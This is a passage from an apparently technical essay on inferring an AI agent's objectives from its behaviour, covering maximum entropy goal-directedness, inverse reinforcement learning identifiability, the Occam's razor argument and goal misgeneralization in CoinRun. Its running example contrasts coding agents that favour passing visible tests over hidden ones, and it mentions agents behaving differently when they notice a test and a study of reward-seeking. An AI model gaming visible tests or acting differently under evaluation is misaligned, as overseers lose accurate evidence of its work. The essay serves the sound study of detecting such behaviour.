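Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, took up that prior question. They describe a system in two ways and compare the predictions. As a device, the system follows a rule that turns its inputs directly into outputs. As an agent, it has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it. If both descriptions start out equally probable, Bayes' rule gives

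P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the candidate goals, and M_d is its probability averaged over all the candidate rules.

One test of this method used a triangle moving around a grid that contained four coloured balloons. The candidate goals were the four balloons, and the calculation allowed for every possible rate of error. The candidate rules could use only the triangle's last move and whatever was directly in front of it. The table shows the negative log-likelihood of some of the paths under each description, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

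| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then goes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct path's difference of 6.85 makes the agent description about 940 times as probable as the device description. The triangle that took nearly twice as many steps as it needed still counts as an agent, because it is hard to reach a distant balloon by following a simple rule. The figure of 30.3 for the triangle that switched goals comes from a version of the calculation that allows such switches. With a single fixed goal, the figure was 92.1, and the same path would have been classified as a device's.

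For the random path, the calculation gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, but both descriptions predicted the moves worse than random guessing, which has a negative log-likelihood of 138.6 for 100 choices among four moves. The calculation only compares the two descriptions with each other, so one can get a high probability even when both predict poorly.

The result also depends on which goals are on the list. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was decisively classified as a device, but "avoid walls" was not one of the four candidate goals, so the calculation never tested the goal an onlooker would think of first. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer. They consider a thermostat a borderline case because "heat when the temperature is low" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple. The network that picks moves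 in the Go program AlphaGo is purely reactive, but "it wants to win" describes it far more briefly than a list of its weights.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the device with a simpler baseline, random choice. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better an objective predicts an agent's choices than random guessing would.

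An objective on its own does not predict mistakes, so the measure has to allow for agents of every level of competence. For each average level of utility that any policy could reach, from the worst possible to the best, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that reaches exactly that level. They then use whichever of these policies best predicts the agent. In a Markov decision process there is one such policy for each level, and it has the exponential form of maximum entropy IRL with its own value of β. Here β can also be negative, down to minus infinity for an agent that always picks the worst option. The measure is then

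MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ Σ_t ( ln π_β(a_t | s_t) − ln(1/n_t) ) ]

Here U is the candidate objective, π is the agent's actual policy and π_β is the policy that U predicts at a given β. The agent takes action a_t in state s_t, with n_t actions available. Each term is the log-probability that π_β assigns to a_t, minus the log-probability of a_t under random guessing.

The paper's first example is a mouse with a piece of cheese to its left or right. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Suppose the objective gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting β is ln 2, which makes the predicted rate 80% too. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would have a MEG of 0.69, the highest possible for one choice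 between two options.

MEG is never negative, and its upper limit rises with the number of decisions and the number of options in each. Doubling every utility leaves MEG unchanged, because the best-fitting β halves. If the agent cannot influence a quantity, MEG for that quantity is zero.

To compute MEG for a known objective:

1. Guess a value of β.
2. Work backwards from the last decision to find the policy that the objective predicts at that β.
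3. Compare the agent's average utility with that policy's average utility.
4. Raise β if the agent did better, and lower it if the agent did worse.
5. Repeat until the two match, then compute the formula above.

The search over β for a known objective has no false peaks to stop at. When the observer doesn't know the objective, a second algorithm adjusts both β and the objective, which can be represented as a neural network, and reports the highest MEG it finds. This second search can stop too early, so its answer is only a lower bound.

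### MEG for the two coding agents

Since exactly one patch passes the visible tests on every task, a policy that pursues V picks that patch at some fixed rate, and the best-fitting rate for Agent 1 is its actual score of 96.2%. The MEG for V is then

0.962 ln 0.962 + 0.038 ln 0.038 − ln 0.5 = 0.53

The same calculation with the other scores gives the rest of the table. The last column allows any weighted combination of V and H.

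| | MEG for V | MEG for H | MEG for the best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Agent 2 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Both agents have the same MEG for H because they score the same on it. But when V is already included, adding H raises MEG by about 0.01 for Agent 1 and about 0.08 for Agent 2. This difference agrees with the weights that maximum entropy IRL gave.

The differences also show how quickly evidence builds up. Agent 1's choices favour V over H by 0.44 per task, so if the two start out equally probable, V would typically be about 80 times as probable as H after ten tasks. Agent 2's choices favour H by only 0.08 per task, so the evaluator would need nearly 60 tasks to become as sure of H.

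Agent 2 could be trying as hard as it can, even though its MEG of 0.09 is low compared with the maximum of 0.69. MEG measures how much evidence the behaviour gives of an aim and doesn't correct for ability, so a weak agent scores low however hard it tries. On the measure that Everitt and colleagues use, Agent 2 would get the top mark if 71% is the best it can do.

### Easy goals, narrow goals and reliable failures

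A perfect score can be very weak evidence of an aim. Suppose both patches compile on 90% of tasks, only one compiles on the remaining 10%, and an agent always submits code that compiles. It scores 100% on compiling, but on most tasks either patch would have compiled, so those tasks add nothing to its MEG. Its total MEG for compiling is 0.1 × 0.69, or about 0.07, which is less than Agent 2's MEG for H, on which it scores 71%.

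MacDermott and colleagues found the same effect in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in one top corner and has to reach the other without stepping onto the cliff between them, while a wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and computed the best policy for each size. MEG for the true goal was 37.8 with one square, 21.4 with two, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. It was lower for the larger goals because many more policies do well when the goal is large.

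When the algorithm was free to choose the objective itself, the figures stayed between 32 and 35 for every size of goal. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so an objective that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better than the true one did. (With a one-square goal the free search found 34.3, less than the 37.8 for the true objective, presumably because it stopped short of the best answer.)

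The coding example can go wrong in the same way. An agent might want its patch to pass at least one of the two sets of tests, without caring which. In a conflict case either patch would do, but the agent might always take the V patch out of habit. Its true objective would then have a MEG of 0.49, because it predicts only the choices on ordinary tasks, while V would have a MEG of 0.69, because it predicts every choice. An evaluator who went by the higher figure would wrongly conclude that the agent wanted to pass the visible tests. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* discusses the general problem of telling an agent directed at one goal from an agent directed at a more finely specified one, and argues that measures based on a system's internal states face the same problem.

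Reliable failure is as informative as reliable success. Because β can be negative, an agent that always avoids the cheese has the same MEG, 0.69, as one that always finds it. Both results are very unlikely to be accidental. If the evaluator looked only at conflict cases, where Agent 1 scores 92% on V and 8% on H, both metrics would have a MEG of 0.41, which would not show whether Agent 1 is seeking V or avoiding H. To distinguish seeking from avoiding, MacDermott and colleagues suggest a signed version of MEG that is negative when the agent scores worse than random.

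Their other CliffWorld experiment shows how quickly MEG falls when an agent makes careless mistakes. MEG for the environment's own reward was only 2.4 when the agent chose 10% of its actions at random, and 0.2 when it chose 50% at random. These figures are probably low because the exponential rule assigns much lower probability to serious mistakes than to minor ones. A random move is as likely to take the agent off a cliff as to waste a step, so the agent looks less interested in staying alive than it is.

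### Means that look like ends

An agent that wants one thing often has to pursue another on the way, and a theorem in the same paper shows when the means will look at least as much like the aim as the end does. Let D be the agent's decisions, T the end and S the means. The condition is that once an observer knows S, learning what the agent decided would tell them nothing more about T. The theorem then states that

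MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_S(D)

where the MEG for a variable is the highest MEG for any objective that depends on that variable alone.

The proof builds an objective for the means out of any objective for the end. It gives each value s of the means the average utility of the ends that follow from it:

U_S(s) = Σ_t P(t | s) · U_T(t)

Under this condition, P(t | s) does not depend on the agent's policy. Every policy therefore has the same expected utility under U_S as under U_T, so the two objectives predict the same behaviour. This means that for every objective about the end, some objective about the means predicts equally well, and others may predict better.

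Suppose Agent 1 really wants a high grade, and the grade depends only on the visible tests. Then the MEG for V must be at least as high as the MEG for the grade. Here both are 0.53, and no number of such tasks would show which of the two the agent wants.

The condition does not always hold. A cook who tastes each pot of soup before salting it adds a lot to some pots and none to others. The taste depends on both the added salt and how salty the soup already was, so the cook won't seem to be aiming for any particular amount of added salt. An observer can mistake a means for an end only when the agent's preference about the means is the same in all circumstances.

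The theorem implies that if an agent can affect next week only through tomorrow's state of the world, an agent directed at next week must also look directed at tomorrow. An observer worried about the agent's long-term plans can therefore get evidence that it has a goal without waiting a week, though identifying the goal may take longer.

### Choosing what to measure

MEG depends heavily on which quantities the observer includes. An evaluator who never recorded V would find a MEG of 0.09 for H and conclude that Agent 1 was barely pursuing anything. Including the agent's own actions is equally unhelpful. Any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation has the highest possible MEG for its actions, because one can always invent an objective that rewards exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues note that measuring how far a language model is directed at producing the text it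 writes would reveal very little. They suggest leaving the actions out and considering only the actions' effects. Another remedy is to penalize complicated objectives, as the Bayesian methods do.

The figures also apply only to the situations in which the observer measured them. On tasks without conflict cases, Agent 1 would have a MEG of 0.60 for both V and H. Two almost identical policies can get very different figures if a different first move takes them into different parts of the environment. An objective that the agent really has should keep predicting its choices after the setting changes, unlike one that was only correlated with it in the original setting, but MEG as it stands does not test for this.

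Computing MEG requires information about how other policies would have fared in the same environment, which records of past behaviour alone don't provide. It may also take too much computing power in large environments. The CliffWorld experiments, which ran on a laptop, had only 40 squares.

### Goal-directedness in language models

In most studies of language models, researchers have supplied an objective and tested how well it accounts for what the model does. Everitt and colleagues gave block-stacking tasks to eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. All eight have long since been superseded. The models had to build the tallest tower and also to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes only stating a plan and sometimes carrying it out. While they built, one action in five went wrong at random, and irrelevant passages from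 Wikipedia sometimes interrupted them.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to making full use of their abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something about the model, not just the task. The measure also differed from skill. For example, GPT-4o built a tower to a given plan almost perfectly but did no better than the other models when it also had to make the plan.

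In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and got readings between 9.65 and 11.32 centimetres for four of them. The measurements were typically off by about a tenth of a block's height, so it could not tell those four apart. It wrote that it should probably measure again, but built a poor pair of towers without doing so. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers slightly, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its abilities allowed.

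These tests measured only how far the models pursued the goal in the prompt. As Everitt and colleagues point out, developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would discourage careful measurement. A model that stops after one reading may be making little effort, or it may be pursuing brevity effectively. The study could not distinguish these explanations because it did not include a second candidate objective.

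*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests how well one candidate objective, reaching a marked square by the best route, predicts a model's moves. The researchers gave this task to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on grids of different sizes. The best route predicted 97.3% of its moves on 7 by 7 grids and 78.7% on 15 by 15 grids. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not just favouring certain directions.

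The researchers then added a key to the grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were steps towards the key. In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs, and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). "Reach the goal" predicts most of this behaviour, but not the model's tendency to go for useless keys. The researchers suspect that the model has learned from its training data that keys in games are worth having.

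They also looked for the model's internal map of the grid, since a move that is wrong on the real grid can be right on that map. They trained a small network to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity, with about 70% accuracy. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. This is some evidence that the model was pursuing the goal with a faulty map. However, the share is hard to judge without a baseline. There are only four directions, and one or two of them are usually correct on any map, so some of the wrong moves would be right even on an unrelated map. Across all moves, the decoded map predicted the model's choices slightly less well than the real grid did.

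## Why behaviour alone does not fix the objective

Inverse reinforcement learning and MEG both assume a rule linking what an agent wants to what it does. The evaluator of the two coding agents, for example, used the exponential rule. Even if that rule is right, many different rewards can produce the same choices. The choices also don't show that the rule is right, so an observer who is free to change it can attribute almost any objective to any agent.

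### Rewards that produce the same choices

Suppose first that an agent never makes a mistake. A reward of zero everywhere fits anything the agent does, because that reward always satisfies Ng and Russell's condition. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the agent's choices.

Potential shaping is a less obvious ambiguity. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it with a function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential. If R₁ is the original reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′, the shaped reward is

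R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent collects the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays the potential of the state it leaves. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The second bracket cancels the γΦ(s₁) from the first, the third cancels the γ²Φ(s₂) from the second, and so on. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, and it depends on where the agent started, not on what it chose. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, so the same policy remains best.

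If γ is 0.9 per hour, and the airport queue has a potential of 10 while everywhere else has a potential of 0, the driver receives a bonus of 9 for joining the queue and a penalty of 10 for leaving it an hour later. Discounted by an hour, the penalty is worth 9, so it cancels the bonus. A driver who likes joining queues and dislikes leaving them can therefore behave exactly like one who doesn't care about either.

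When an action has uncertain results, the observer also can't tell how the reward divides among them. An action with two equally likely results might bring a reward of 1 in both cases, or 2 in one case and nothing in the other. The average reward is the same, so the agent behaves the same way. Skalse and Abate call this kind of change to the reward "redistribution".

### Which ambiguities matter

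Ambiguity about the reward does not matter if every reward that fits the behaviour gives the same answer to the observer's question. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in an environment identically if and only if they differ only by potential shaping, redistribution and rescaling. They then work out how much an observer could learn from unlimited data about agents that choose in different ways.

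| How the agent chooses | Can the observer find the best policy in the same environment? | Can the observer rank all policies there? | Does either guarantee hold in a changed environment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | Yes, if the agent uses every action that ties for best | No, except in trivial cases | No |
| By the exponential rule, with known β | Yes | Yes | No |

An agent's mistakes help identify its objective. A perfect agent's choices show only which action is best, but an agent that follows the exponential rule picks slightly worse actions often and much worse ones rarely, so the frequencies show how much the actions differ in value. Unequal frequencies also rule out a reward of zero, under which the agent would choose every action equally often.

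The last column is worrying for anyone who wants to use an agent's objective to predict what it will do elsewhere. If the potential of the airport queue is raised from 10 to 1,000, the bonus becomes 900 and the charge 1,000. The driver with a γ of 0.9 still behaves the same way. But for a driver with a γ of 0.8, the charge is worth only 800, so each visit to the queue brings an extra 100. An observer who learned this reward from the first driver and used it to predict the second would expect the second to be unusually keen to join the queue. Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen however small the change in γ. Some of the rewards that fit any given behaviour are almost exact opposites of each other under the new discount factor.

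A change in the results of actions has the same effect. To adapt an example of theirs, suppose a robot walks on an icy grid, where a step to the right moves it straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives 5 for the upward diagonal and −1 for each of the other two. Both average 1 for a step to the right. The signs are reversed for moves to the left, so a step to the left averages −1 under both, and vertical steps average 0. Both rewards therefore favour stepping right on ice. On dry ground, where a step to the right always goes straight right, the first reward still favours stepping right, but the second favours stepping left.

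### Changing the environment

An observer who knows how the agent chooses can remove much of this ambiguity by watching it in several environments. The queue bonus and charge cancel at a γ of 0.9 but not at 0.8, so watching drivers with the same objective but different patience would show whether the bonus exists. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch analysed this in 2021 for agents that follow the maximum entropy model. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016, for agents that always choose optimally, that an observer who could see the best policy under every possible set of transition probabilities would be unsure only of the reward's scale and an added constant, neither of which affects the agent's preferences.

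The choice of environments matters more than the amount of data. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study an observer who acts first and watches another agent respond, as a ranger does with a poacher. If the ranger patrols the northern site half the time, a poacher who values that site at 10 and meeting a patrol at −8 expects 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 6 from it. So does a poacher who values the site at 6 and doesn't mind meeting a patrol. The two will behave identically for as long as the ranger keeps this schedule. If the ranger patrols the north all the time, the first poacher expects 2 and the second still expects 6.

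Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games one routine is not enough to infer the other agent's reward, even with unlimited observations. Their algorithm picks the routines that should reveal most about that reward. The loss from acting on the inferred reward then shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of interactions, so four times as many interactions roughly halve it. No method can improve on this rate in general. This guarantee applies when the poacher follows the exponential rule.

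### A planner and a reward

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann removed that kind of assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is its reward function and p is its planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, bias and error. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R) and has to infer both p and R from it.

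An agent's objective can't be inferred from its policy π alone. Any reward fits the behaviour perfectly when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π, so the behaviour can't rule out any reward.

For example, all four accounts below predict exactly Agent 1's 98% on ordinary tasks and 92% in conflict cases.

| Account | Planner | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Exponential rule with β = 1 | 3.17 for passing V, 0.72 for passing H |
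| Reversed | Exponential rule with β = −1 | −3.17 for passing V, −0.72 for passing H |
| Habit | Produces the 98% and 92% rates whatever the reward | None |
| Mistaken | Wants the working patch but misidentifies it on 2% of ordinary tasks and in 92% of conflict cases | 1 for passing H, nothing for V |

In the reversed account, Agent 1 wants its code to fail but is very bad at getting what it wants. The exponential rule multiplies β by the reward, and the minus signs on the two cancel, so no choice could distinguish this account from the noisy one.

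Someone who only wants to predict Agent 1 doesn't need to know which account is true. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the Occam's razor paper, compares the situation to general relativity and a rival theory that makes identical predictions. No evidence can change the relative probability of those two theories.

Which account is true matters to someone who wants to help the agent or change it. Suppose the developers build a successor with the same reward but much better judgement about code. If the mistaken account is true, the successor's score on H will rise towards 100%. If the noisy account is true, better judgement will do little for H, because the agent mostly wants something else. If the reversed account is true, correcting the planner would produce an agent that deliberately submits broken code. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the general risk by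 regret, the gap between what an assistant achieves for someone and the best it could have achieved. Whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward that fits the person's behaviour.

### Why more observations do not help

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the agent's complete policy, which is what it would do in every situation. (Real evaluators know far less, especially if the agent acts differently when it notices a test.) A new environment only adds more situations. The habit account covers them with a longer list of habits, and in the reversed account the minus signs still cancel. Testing in new environments therefore works for a perfect agent but fails for an agent of unknown rationality.

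An evaluator might test the mistaken account by letting Agent 1 see the hidden tests. If it still chose the V patch, it would seem not to care about H. But someone could defend the account by adding that Agent 1 distrusts what it has seen. Although most people would find this addition contrived, no observation of Agent 1's choices rules it out.

### Why simplicity does not help either

The natural response is to prefer the simplest account that fits. Scientists do this all the time, since infinitely many theories fit any set of data. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it fails here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. The argument has four steps:

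1. A program for any pair (p, R) that fits becomes a program for the policy with one short addition, an instruction to run p on R. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy.
2. Other short additions turn a program for the policy into a pair. One treats the policy as a habit and sets the reward to zero. Another uses a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else. These pairs are barely more complex than the policy, so they are among the simplest that fit.
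3. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes two minus signs. Whatever the true pair is, its reverse is about equally simple.
4. A pair that people would find reasonable has to specify which choices are mistakes and how serious they are. The policy doesn't contain that information, so a reasonable pair is probably more complex than the absurd ones in step 2.

If all four steps hold, a preference for simplicity favours the absurd pairs over the reasonable one and cannot distinguish the reasonable pair from its exact reverse.

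Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first three steps for any programming language that can express the additions briefly, and offer the fourth as a conjecture. In an experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. To separate what a buyer wants from the buyer's error, an observer would need to know the size of this bias for each product and each person. Judgements about what counts as rational also differ between cultures, and some people change theirs after hearing an argument. So a reasonable pair contains information about whoever is judging as well as about the agent.

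Counting a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference, because a program that acts from habit runs as fast as the policy it copies. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the examples in step 2. But one could still meet that requirement by treating the agent as acting from habit in half of all situations and choosing perfectly in the rest.

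### What the argument assumes

Two accounts that are "about equally simple" can still differ greatly in probability. Under the usual simplicity prior, each additional bit of program halves an account's probability, so a gap of 20 bits makes one account about a million times as probable as another. The size of the gap depends on the programming language. In a report published by NIPS (2018), a reviewer of the submitted version made a similar complaint and asked for an upper limit on the constant that measures these gaps. The reviewer also thought the assumption behind the fourth step strong and unjustified, but the authors' reply resolved that objection. Despite the criticisms, the reviewer expected the main conclusion to hold and considered the failure of simplicity the paper's real contribution.

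The second step also depends heavily on the word "habit". The shortest program for a chess master's moves would probably contain a description of winning and a method of searching for it. Armstrong and Mindermann's construction would label that whole program a planner and add a reward of zero, so the goal would still be there, inside the planner. This doesn't solve the problem for an observer who sees only behaviour, but it suggests that the habit account is less of a rival than it looks. The reversed account is a more serious problem, because it changes which outcomes count as good for the agent.

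Another NIPS reviewer objected that the paper included no experiments with people, and that existing methods perform well enough in practice even if they don't recover the true reward. The second point is a fair defence of using inverse reinforcement learning to imitate a driver, but a much weaker one when the purpose is to find out what the driver wants.

### Normative assumptions

People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour, and call these normative assumptions. Some are about rewards (for example, few people want to be in pain), and others are about planners (for example, people usually do better on easy problems than on hard ones).

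A few such assumptions considerably narrow the possible explanations of Agent 1's behaviour. If the agent does not systematically choose what it likes least, we can rule out the reversed account. If it believes what it can plainly see, we can test the mistaken account by showing it the hidden tests. Economists use a related device, the exclusion restriction, which assumes that some factor affects an agent's beliefs but not its wants, or the reverse.

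The behaviour can't confirm these assumptions, but other evidence may support them. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which beats everything Bob could have except four tens, and he is betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. An observer who could read Alice's decision procedure might see whether it calculates from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when her chance of winning is high or when it is low. The observer would still have to know that the part labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning.

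Watching Alice play other hands would also help, for instance ones where she knows Bob's cards, but this assumes that she still wants the same thing and now understands her position. Developers of AI systems have an advantage over Alice's observer because they know how they trained the system. Training that repeatedly strengthened whatever earned a reward is unlikely to have produced an agent that wants to avoid success but fails to do so.

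An observer who knows something about the planner, but not everything, can try to learn the rest from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 with a model that started by assuming approximately rational choice and then adapted to the agent's systematic errors. Skalse and Abate report that the attempt ran into significant practical difficulties.

### When the assumed rule is slightly wrong

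Observers therefore have to assume a rule of choice, and at least for people, that rule will never be exactly right. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines how accurate the assumed rule must be before the inferred reward can be trusted. Skalse and Abate later extend this analysis to a case where the agent chooses by one rule, the observer assumes another, and the inferred reward explains the behaviour perfectly under the assumed rule. They ask how far that reward can be from the true one.

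An observer who assumes the exponential rule with the wrong β gets every reward wrong by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. No other error in the exponential rule is sure to leave the whole ranking correct. An observer who needs only the best policy can be wrong about much more, as long as the agent's most frequent choice in each situation is the best one and the agent tries every action sometimes. An observer who assumes that the agent chooses perfectly cannot tolerate any error in that assumption.

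A small error about the discount factor can lead an observer to infer a reward that conflicts with the behaviour it was meant to explain. Suppose the driver's γ is 0.9, an hour at the rank is worth 10 and queueing is worth −5, so that joining the queue is worth 9 × 10 − 5 = 85. An observer who thinks γ is 0.89 will find the driver's behaviour equally consistent with a reward that adds a bonus of 8,900 for joining the queue and a penalty of 10,000 for leaving it, because 0.89 × 10,000 = 8,900. At the driver's real γ, the penalty is worth 9,000 when the driver joins, so the additions lower the value of joining by 100, from 85 to −15. The inferred reward therefore implies that the driver should avoid the queue, although the observer saw the driver join it every time.

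Skalse and Abate prove that any error in γ or in the transition probabilities, however small, allows mistakes of this kind. On their scale, where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 means that they are opposites, no observer with such an error can guarantee that the inferred reward is less than 0.5 from the true one. This is a problem for inferring people's objectives, because many psychological studies find that people don't discount the future by a constant factor, so every value of γ is wrong.

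A small error in the observed behaviour can also reverse the inferred preference. Two agents that barely care which tests they pass might pick the V patch in 50.5% and 49.5% of conflict cases. Their preferences are opposite, but their behaviour differs by only one percentage point, which an evaluator could easily miss in a few hundred tasks. Skalse and Abate show that every rule in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward has this weakness. It matters little for Agent 1, whose 92% is far from the 50% that would indicate indifference.

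These are worst cases. The reward with the bonus of 8,900 fits the driver's behaviour, but nobody would propose it without a reason. Skalse and Abate find that preferring more plausible rewards can remove the problem if the observer rules out the troublesome rewards altogether. Redistribution disappears if the reward depends only on the current state and action, and potential shaping disappears if the agent gets a reward for only one kind of transition. But the true reward has to satisfy the same restriction, or the observer will have excluded it. The calculation for the coding agents avoids the problem with γ in another way, because each task ends after one choice and so there is nothing to discount.

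Experimental results are less alarming than the theorems. In 2021, Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan simulated several human biases. According to Skalse and Abate's summary, a wrong model of how people choose could lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model improved.

### Reporting every reward that fits

Since the data usually allow many rewards, an observer can report all of them, called the feasible reward set, instead of choosing one. Ng and Russell's inequality already defines this set for a perfect agent. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) extends it to groups of imperfect agents that share an objective. The observer needs only a limit ε on how far each agent falls short of the best possible total reward, not a formula for the agents' mistakes. A reward is feasible if every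 agent's shortfall under that reward is within its limit.

To apply the method to Agent 1, suppose its reward is w for passing V and 1 − w for passing H, with w between 0 and 1. It earns 0.962w + 0.710(1 − w) per task on average. The best possible agent would pass both sets on the 70% of ordinary tasks and choose the patch with the higher reward in conflict cases, earning 0.7 + 0.3 × max(w, 1 − w). Agent 1's shortfall is the difference between these two averages, and each limit on the shortfall leaves a range of feasible values of w.

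| Largest shortfall allowed | Feasible values of w, the weight on V |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.49 to 0.63 |
| 0.05 | 0.43 to 1 |
| 0.15 | 0.25 to 1 |
| 0.29 | 0 to 1 |

With a limit of 0.05, the evaluator can say that Agent 1 cares about V at least three quarters as much as it cares about H. With a limit of 0.29, the evaluator can't rule out the mistaken account, in which Agent 1 cares only about H and is poor at achieving it. A limit of 0.02 rules out the most objectives, but the true one may be among them. For example, an agent that cares only about V and fails it on 3.8% of tasks has a shortfall of 0.038, which is over the limit.

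Observing more agents can narrow the set of feasible rewards, because a reward has to satisfy every agent's limit. Kim and colleagues prove that the set never grows as agents are added, and that it shrinks if a new agent has a low enough limit and spends enough time on combinations of state and action that the others never tried. The limit may have to be very low. If earlier agents covered 50 combinations and the new one spends 10% of its time on others, the condition guarantees that the set shrinks only when the new agent's limit is below 0.1/50, or 0.002, on a scale where the rewards for all combinations add up to 1.

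They also show that observers can learn what perfect behaviour would look like without seeing any agent that comes close to it. This requires every seriously wrong reward to push at least one agent over its limit. A bad agent can therefore be more informative than another fairly good one. In some of their constructed cases, the error of maximum entropy IRL stays the same size while the feasible set converges to the right answer. One reason is that methods that maximize likelihood tend to give high rewards to whatever agents do often, including their common mistakes.

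Even so, a constant reward remains feasible whatever the agents do, so the observer still needs a reason to exclude it. The limits must also be true. A limit on Agent 1's shortfall easily rules out the reversed account, because an agent that wanted only to fail V but passed it 96.2% of the time would have a shortfall of 0.962. But the evaluator must get that limit from a source other than Agent 1's choices.

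## Putting candidate objectives in conflict

An experimenter can create conflict cases instead of waiting for them to occur. Researchers first did this with agents that play simple video games, where they could create a conflict just by moving an object. With language models, they have had to change the model's beliefs.

### Moving the coin

The coin experiment mentioned earlier comes from *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), which used a platform game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. The researchers trained it on 100,000 randomly generated levels, then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere within reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end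 of the level. A 2022 version of the paper gave this kind of failure its usual name, goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but does not pursue the objective its trainers intended.

No one could have detected the problem from training scores, because both objectives earned the same reward on every training level. Koch and colleagues compare this to the identifiability problem in inverse reinforcement learning.

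They then trained more agents with the coin in a random place on 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the training levels. The more training levels had a randomly placed coin, the less often the agent ignored the coin in the test. Even these agents' training scores would be weak evidence of what they had learned. When the coin is placed randomly on 2% of levels, an agent that always runs safely to the end still collects it on at least 98% of them, so it scores at most two percentage points less than a perfect coin-seeker. The difference is much larger in a test that places the coin randomly on every level.

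In another experiment, the reward was a yellow gem placed at random in a maze. The test mazes contained a yellow star and a red gem instead, and the agent nearly always went to the star, although nothing in training had favoured colour over shape. A third game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. When Koch and colleagues provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were useless.

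These tests separate only the candidates that the experimenter has thought of. Moving the coin shows that the CoinRun agent's objective isn't to get the coin, but it doesn't show whether the objective is to reach the end of the level or to keep moving right. Distinguishing those two would take another test, such as a level that ends on the left.

### Reward-seeking

In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of reward-seeking in language models. The grader a model tries to satisfy may be a reward model in training, an automated test in an evaluation, or a monitor after release.

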